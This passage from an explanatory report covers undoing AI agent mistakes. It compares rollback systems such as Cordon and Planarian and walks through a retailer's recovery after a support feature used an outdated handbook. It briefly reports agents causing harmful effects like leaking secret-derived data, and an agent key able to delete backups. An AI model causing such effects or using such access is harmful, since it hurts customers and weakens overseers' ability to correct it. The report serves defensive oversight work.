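| SagaLLM | Completed steps in a workflow, through compensating actions in reverse order | Correct compensating actions, which a language model writes in advance |
| STRATUS | An attempted repair that makes a problem worse, by undoing the recorded actions | Actions that can be undone, and a severity score that detects the harm |
| Cordon | Local changes and outgoing effects that it hasn't released yet | Tools that run through Cordon, and rules that recognize a harmful combination |
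| Planarian | Files, running programs and supported changes to outside services | A working compensation for each outside change, and no one else changing the same data |

The tests measured different things, so they don't establish which system is best. Kang and colleagues tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's approach, but not STRATUS, on simulated customer service. Its average task score was higher than an unprotected agent's in 7 of 18 combinations of model and task type, including 4 of 6 for airlines but 1 of 6 for retail. They caution that the adaptation isn't a validated copy of SagaLLM. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than successful recoveries.

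Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as sending out information derived from a secret. An unprotected agent caused the effect in all 45. Defenses modeled on existing methods prevented it in 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows themselves and used only one model, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle problems they hadn't anticipated. Their test of undoing changes was smaller. It covered five failed runs, with 15 successful checks afterward.

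Planarian's prototype can compensate for changes to databases. In one transaction, it saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows were affected. To undo the change, it writes the old values back. It rejects in advance any database change it cannot compensate for. After a rollback, the agent receives a description of what happened in the abandoned attempt, which should make it less likely to repeat the mistake.

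Planarian added 1–3% to completion times in tests on system and database administration. Its most striking result, a 15-fold higher score, came from an agent that could return to earlier points in a Mario video game. A support desk can't return to a point before a customer was affected. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is working with, but employees edit the retailer's tickets all day.

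Even these partial methods seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* counted 27 works out of 435, about 6%, that offered any rollback. The share among working systems is probably higher, because the 435 include benchmarks and studies of failures, which have nothing to roll back. The survey describes its collection as a limited map of the research, not a full census, and it doesn't measure how many commercial products offer rollback. More broadly, it found that researchers have worked more on helping agents store and retrieve information than on correcting it.

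### Six hours with the wrong handbook

At 9 a.m., someone accidentally replaces the retailer's support handbook with last year's version. The old handbook allows returns for 60 days instead of 30, requires a photo for every damage claim, and treats any login from a new phone as suspicious. At 3 p.m., an employee notices a reply promising a customer 60 days to return an item. By then the feature has used the old handbook in 500 cases: 125 refund requests, 25 account locks and 350 replies.

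The employee first stops the feature by cutting off the executor and holding everything in the outbox. She then restores the correct handbook but keeps a copy of the wrong one, because investigators will need it. Employees handle urgent new cases while the feature is off.

An engineer then searches the decision records for the old handbook's version number. Searching for cases between nine and three would be less reliable, since a server may have kept using a stored copy of the old handbook after three. She also has to find what other programs did with the feature's output. One program will issue refunds that night for tickets marked "damaged: yes", so she pauses it as well.

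The 500 cases were decided using the wrong handbook, but most of the decisions may still be right. The retailer sorts them by how quickly the harm is growing and whether it can be reversed. It reviews account locks first, because customers remain shut out until someone does. Unlocking all 25 accounts at once would be faster, but it would let any real thieves back in. Refused refunds come next, then replies that customers might soon act on. Refunds already paid can wait, unless the payment provider can still cancel them.

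Employees now decide each case again under the correct handbook. They consider the whole case, because a customer who was refused for lack of a photo may also have returned the item too late. Suppose they find 75 wrong results:

| Decision | Cases reviewed | Wrong results | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account locks | 25 | 10 unjustified locks | Unlock the accounts and honor offers that expired in the meantime |
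| Refund requests | 125 | 18 wrongly paid, 7 wrongly refused | Let the 18 customers keep the money; pay the other 7 with $5 extra |
| Replies | 350 | 28 promised 60 days, 12 demanded an unnecessary photo | Keep the promises; withdraw the demands |

At $60 each, the 18 wrong payments cost $1,080. The retailer could ask for the money back, but the customers did nothing wrong and had already heard that their refunds were approved. For larger amounts, asking might be reasonable. To keep the 28 promises, the retailer needs to add an exception to each customer's order. Otherwise the feature will follow the correct handbook and refuse a return on day 45, breaking the retailer's promise.

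If each lock or refund takes 80 seconds to review and each reply takes 30, one employee needs about six hours and 15 minutes. If she catches 90% of the errors, she will miss seven or eight of the 75, so a second employee should check a sample. The retailer could also run the 500 cases through the feature again with the correct handbook and review those with different results first. The feature shouldn't make the final decisions, because the same model may repeat mistakes that the handbook didn't cause.

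A small program can pay the seven refunds and add the $5. It should have a spending cap, use one idempotency key per case, and check each order again immediately before paying. The retailer can try the program on one case before running it on the rest.

The retailer should tell everyone who received a wrong lock, refusal or reply what happened, what it has changed and how to object. The court in the humanities grants case also ordered the government to notify every affected grantee. The retailer also has to correct its own files. The feature retrieves a customer's earlier tickets, so an old note such as "refused, no evidence of damage" could influence its next decision about her. The retailer should keep the original entry in the log for auditors but give the feature the corrected version.

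Before restarting the feature, the retailer has to prevent the same mistake, for example by having its software reject any handbook that isn't marked as current. Employees have determined the right result for each of the 500 reviewed cases, so the retailer can first test the feature on them in shadow mode. If the results are good, the feature can resume with replies, then a small share of refunds, and finally account locks.

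### Appeals

The search by document version finds cases that share a known cause. For other errors, the retailer needs a way for people to request a new decision.

The customer should be able to reopen her case, and so should an employee or auditor who notices a problem. The decision may also affect other people, such as someone who received the kettle as a present or someone whose address went to a stranger. The feature can sort these appeals, but it shouldn't be able to reject one. A locked-out customer needs a way to appeal without logging in, but the retailer still has to verify her identity because a thief could use the same route.

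An appeal needs one deadline for the customer to file it and another for the retailer to answer it. The retailer might give customers 60 days from the date they were told of a refund decision, and keep the decision records for longer than that. If the retailer discovers its own error after the 60 days, it should still reopen the case. Three working days may be acceptable for answering a refund appeal, but a customer locked out of her account may need an answer within two hours. If the reviewer misses the deadline, a supervisor should take over the case.

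The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the first decision and has the authority to change it. To reduce anchoring, she should enter her own answer before she sees the earlier decision or the model's reason, and then explain any difference. She can probably still guess that the request was refused, since most people appeal only after a refusal. The retailer could make this harder to guess by removing the customer's comments about the first decision and mixing appeals with new requests in one queue, but those comments sometimes contain new facts that the reviewer needs.

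If customers appeal 50 refusals and reviewers reverse 20, the 40% reversal rate applies only to the appealed refusals. The error rate among all refusals may be different, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Some people don't appeal because they give up, don't understand the notice or never learn that the feature made a decision about them.

Complaints are an especially poor way to find errors in a customer's favor. In the handbook example, perhaps eight of the ten wrongly locked-out customers complain, along with three of the seven who were wrongly refused a refund. The 18 who received money by mistake have little reason to complain. Complaints would then reveal 11 of the 35 errors, none of them wrong payments. If the retailer adjusted the feature only in response to complaints, it would keep making refunds easier to get and never notice the wrong payments. Its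 random samples of paid and refused claims would reveal them.

### Practicing a correction

A company can test its recovery plan by running a drill. The retailer could copy its support desk, connect the copy to a test payment system, and process old cases with an outdated handbook. The person running the drill secretly chooses 50 cases for which the handbook produces a wrong result. The employees who monitor the desk shouldn't know when the drill starts, or it won't measure how quickly they notice a problem.

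| Measure | What to count | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong decision until someone reports a problem | 95 minutes |
| Time to stop | From the report until the executor sends its last affected action | 12 minutes |
| Time to correct | From the stop until the last known case has been put right | 26 hours |
| Share of affected cases found | Known wrong cases found, divided by all known wrong cases | 46 of 50, or 92% |

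The retailer should measure the time to stop until the last action occurs, not until someone presses the button. It should report the slowest correction along with the average, since an average of two hours could hide a customer who was locked out for a day. It should also count correct decisions that employees changed by mistake.

Given these results, faster detection would help more than a faster stop. At the handbook example's rate of 500 cases in six hours, the feature would handle about 149 cases in the 107 minutes before it stopped. Cutting the time to stop from 12 minutes to two would reduce that number by about 14, while halving the time to detect would reduce it by about 66.

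The retailer should also practice restoring its data. An employee can restore the newest backup on a spare system and record how old it is, how long the restore takes and which records are missing. She can also try to delete the backup on the test copy, using the feature's own key. If she succeeds, the retailer has the same weakness as PocketOS.

Finding 46 of only 50 known cases is consistent with a true rate from about 81% to 97%. The four missed cases may be more useful than the percentage. For example, the engineer might discover that the model used a stored summary of the handbook, and that the decision record didn't include the handbook version the summary was based on. She could then add that field and repeat the drill to see whether the search finds those cases.
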